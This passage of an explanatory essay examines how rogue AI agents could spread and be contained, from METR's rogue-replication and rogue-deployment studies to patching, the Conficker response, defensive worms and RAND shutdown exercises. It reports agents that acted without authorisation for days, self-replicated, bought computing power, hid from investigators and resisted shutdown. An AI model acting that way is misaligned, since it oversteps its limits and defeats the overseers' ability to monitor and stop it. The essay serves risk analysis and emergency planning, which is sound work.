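The model also covers only worms whose code stays the same after release. That excludes the Toronto worm, which needed no elite exploit. The estimates therefore apply to what AI could help people build, and are of little use for judging the damage an autonomous agent could do.

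### Copies that nobody controls

A destructive worm does most of its damage in days, but METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has studied agents that might keep running for years. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes an AI that could earn money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on more computing power. In 2024 METR developed this into a threat model called "rogue replication", in which agents pay for their own computers and run growing numbers of copies that no person controls. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale.

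Shutting down one server would not end an outbreak, but in the epidemic model an outbreak still shrinks if people remove copies faster than new ones appear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can copy itself reliably.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment" on AI companies' own computers, where they already have access to powerful hardware. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one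 going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The companies could withdraw from the study without public notice and could remove confidential details, so it was not a full audit. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months and planned to repeat the study in late 2026.

OpenAI's experience in July is consistent with both parts of METR's conclusion. The company failed for weeks to see how serious its agents' conduct was, but it removed their accounts within about a day of starting to shut down the tests.

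### Hardware, money and records

The best reason to doubt a lasting outbreak is that agents depend on resources other people own. If an agent rents a single processor for $1.50 an hour, enough for the smaller models in Palisade's tests, it has to earn $36 a day to stay online, and twice that to support a second copy. Wiblin (2026), in a video about METR's findings, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in all four attempts. Newer models may do better, and a worm that runs on stolen processors doesn't have to earn money to keep running.

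Agents also leave records. Wiblin points out that an agent hiding inside a company would show up in cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, which an investigator could compare. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that the agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence, which made their conduct much easier to notice. But somebody has to look at the evidence and act on it. In an OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The agent's run ended two and a half hours after that.

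In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offered another reassurance, that agents could not yet operate by themselves for long periods. That argument is weaker after the attacks on Hugging Face and OpenAI, in which agents kept working towards their goals for days.

Companies that rent out computers could do more to keep hostile agents off their machines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that the US government require them to check the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks check theirs, and refuse service to dangerous ones. The proposal exempts smaller users because checking everybody would be a heavy burden. It might stop somebody from renting thousands of processors for rogue agents, but it would not stop them from renting a single processor.

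### Patching before the attack arrives

AI can help developers write patches, but Halstead and Righetti think it will do less to speed up installation, which depends on millions of separate owners. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti guess that for widely used software today, 90% of users install a patch within two weeks to three months.

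People can move faster in an emergency. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, owners patched 80% of servers within ten days and more than 92% within 23 days. Even that pace would be slow against AI. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos produced a working demonstration of an attack 31 minutes after the patch for the flaw came out.

Halstead and Righetti therefore expect more capable models to favour attackers for the first few weeks or months after release. Later, defenders may benefit more, because developers can use the same models to find flaws before selling their software. One way to shorten the dangerous period is to give trusted defenders a model before everyone else. The median survey respondent thought a four-month head start would reduce the risk, though several doubted that four months was long enough.

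Patches can't help with a stolen password or an agent that someone has tricked. In those cases, defenders have to block traffic, close accounts and warn each other. The quarantine simulations of 2003 suggested that blocking would have to cover nearly all of the internet's main routes within minutes to work. Model providers can act quickly, as Anthropic did when it closed the espionage group's accounts, but only against agents that use their services.

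### What the Conficker Working Group achieved

The campaign against the Conficker worm shows both the value and the limits of what companies can do together. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had released a patch the month before. Each day the infected computers checked a new list of 250 web addresses for instructions, so anyone who controlled one of those addresses might be able to send orders to the whole botnet.

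Researchers worked out how the Conficker worm generated its lists of addresses, so they could predict the addresses and began registering them before the worm's creators could. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition of security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses, later known as the Conficker Working Group. Infected computers then contacted the group instead of the worm's creators, which also let the group estimate how many computers were infected.

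The worm's creators responded with a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. The defenders had only a few weeks before the new lists came into use on 1 April. They persuaded address registries around the world, many of which had never worked together, to block or reserve the addresses. The creators still got an update to some infected machines, which then installed spam software and a fake antivirus program.

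A 2011 review reported that the group's members saw keeping the worm's authors from controlling the botnet as their greatest success, and the millions of computers that remained infected as their greatest failure. The group could tell internet providers which customers had the worm, but it had no right to repair the computers itself. The review also found that the US government had taken little part.

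The group made the infection less useful to criminals but, in terms of the epidemic model, did little to raise the rate at which people removed the worm. The same approach would work less well against AI agents that already have a goal, because they can continue without new orders. Defenders would have to cut off access to something else the agents need, such as a commercial model, and that would take a similar agreement among competing companies.

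### An immune system for computers

Kephart, the IBM researcher who helped develop the epidemic model, wanted computers to produce and share cures without waiting for people. In 1994 he proposed an "immune system" that would work roughly like this.

1. A program on someone's computer notices behaviour typical of a virus and captures a sample.
2. An isolated computer lets the virus infect decoy programs, which do nothing useful.
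3. Software compares the infected decoys to find code that every copy shares, and works out how to remove it.
4. The infected computer receives the cure, and other computers learn to recognise the virus.

Kephart also suggested that an infected computer should warn the computers it had exchanged programs with. Each of them would check itself and pass on the warning only if it found the virus too. The warning would therefore follow the infection and stop at clean machines.

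IBM and the security company Symantec later built a commercial version, and modern antivirus products also collect samples centrally and send updates automatically. This greatly shortens the delay between discovering a virus and protecting other customers. But against improvising agents, the third step has the same weakness as a content filter. An immune system for agents would have to recognise suspicious behaviour instead of shared code, and would probably raise more false alarms.

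### Would defensive agents help?

In August 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed the Toronto worm in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*. He thought people might need to go further and release their own AI agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. Such agents could work at the attackers' speed and reach computers whose owners never install patches, which the Conficker Working Group could not do.

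In August 2003, somebody released a worm that removed another worm. The first, Blaster, was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A week later, Welchia began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Its author also programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

Welchia scanned for machines so heavily that its traffic overwhelmed the networks it was supposed to repair. Administrators who were already dealing with one worm had to remove Welchia as well. It disrupted the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, Air Canada's check-in systems and, in September, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants.

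A modern defensive agent could limit its own traffic and test a repair before installing it. But it would still change computers its makers had never seen, and an unexpected restart might interrupt a factory or a hospital scanner. Even the well-meant Xerox worm crashed 100 machines. Administrators would also have trouble telling a helpful agent from a hostile one, and criminals could hijack the helpful one. Good intentions would not make the access lawful in the United States under the ruling against Robert Morris.

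These objections don't apply to defensive agents that stay on networks whose owners have invited them. Hugging Face used AI this way to analyse its break-in within hours. The comparison with white blood cells fits these agents better than agents that roam the internet, because white blood cells also work inside the body they belong to. Neglected computers would remain unprotected, but their internet providers could disconnect them until the owners repaired them.

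### Plans for an emergency

Governments would have to coordinate the response to an outbreak too large for a group of companies to handle. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organisation RAND ran to see how US leaders might react. The 50 participants, about a third of them current or former officials, played senior members of the government. They first learned of a fictional cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread around the world.

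The participants' first difficulty was not knowing who had attacked. They wanted to prepare for a military conflict if it was China, but wanted China's help with containment if it was a rogue AI, and they could not easily do both. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. Hugging Face faced the same uncertainty in July.

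Participants also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but they didn't know which systems those were or whether the government could organise the shutdown with the companies that owned them. They concluded that the country had neither a detailed plan nor the means to carry one out. Each two-hour exercise assumed a worldwide outbreak, so the results can't be used to estimate how likely one is. The exercises also tested people's decisions, not whether a shutdown would work.

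Vermeer, who also worked on the exercises, examined three last resorts that the United States might use alone and at short notice: building an AI to hunt down the rogue, shutting down parts of the global internet, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics. He found serious limits and risks in all three. A hunting AI could cause the same problems as Welchia, on a much larger scale. Disconnecting networks would also keep repairs from reaching them, as it did during the Morris worm. The pulse would damage the hospitals, power systems and communications that people would need to recover.

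Vermeer left out local and non-technical measures, which are more likely to be useful in a smaller outbreak. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that the response should match the incident's severity. It recommends that governments prepare to order shutdowns, divide networks into separate sections and control who gets computing power. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND report, adds that developers should build security into their systems from the start.

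The summer's incidents drew politicians' attention, and on 30 September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by rogue AI agents, at which METR's president testified (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Emergency powers would bring their own risks. In two of RAND's exercises, participants discussed building shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines, and raised concerns about security and civil rights. A criminal who gained control of such a switch could use it to cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.
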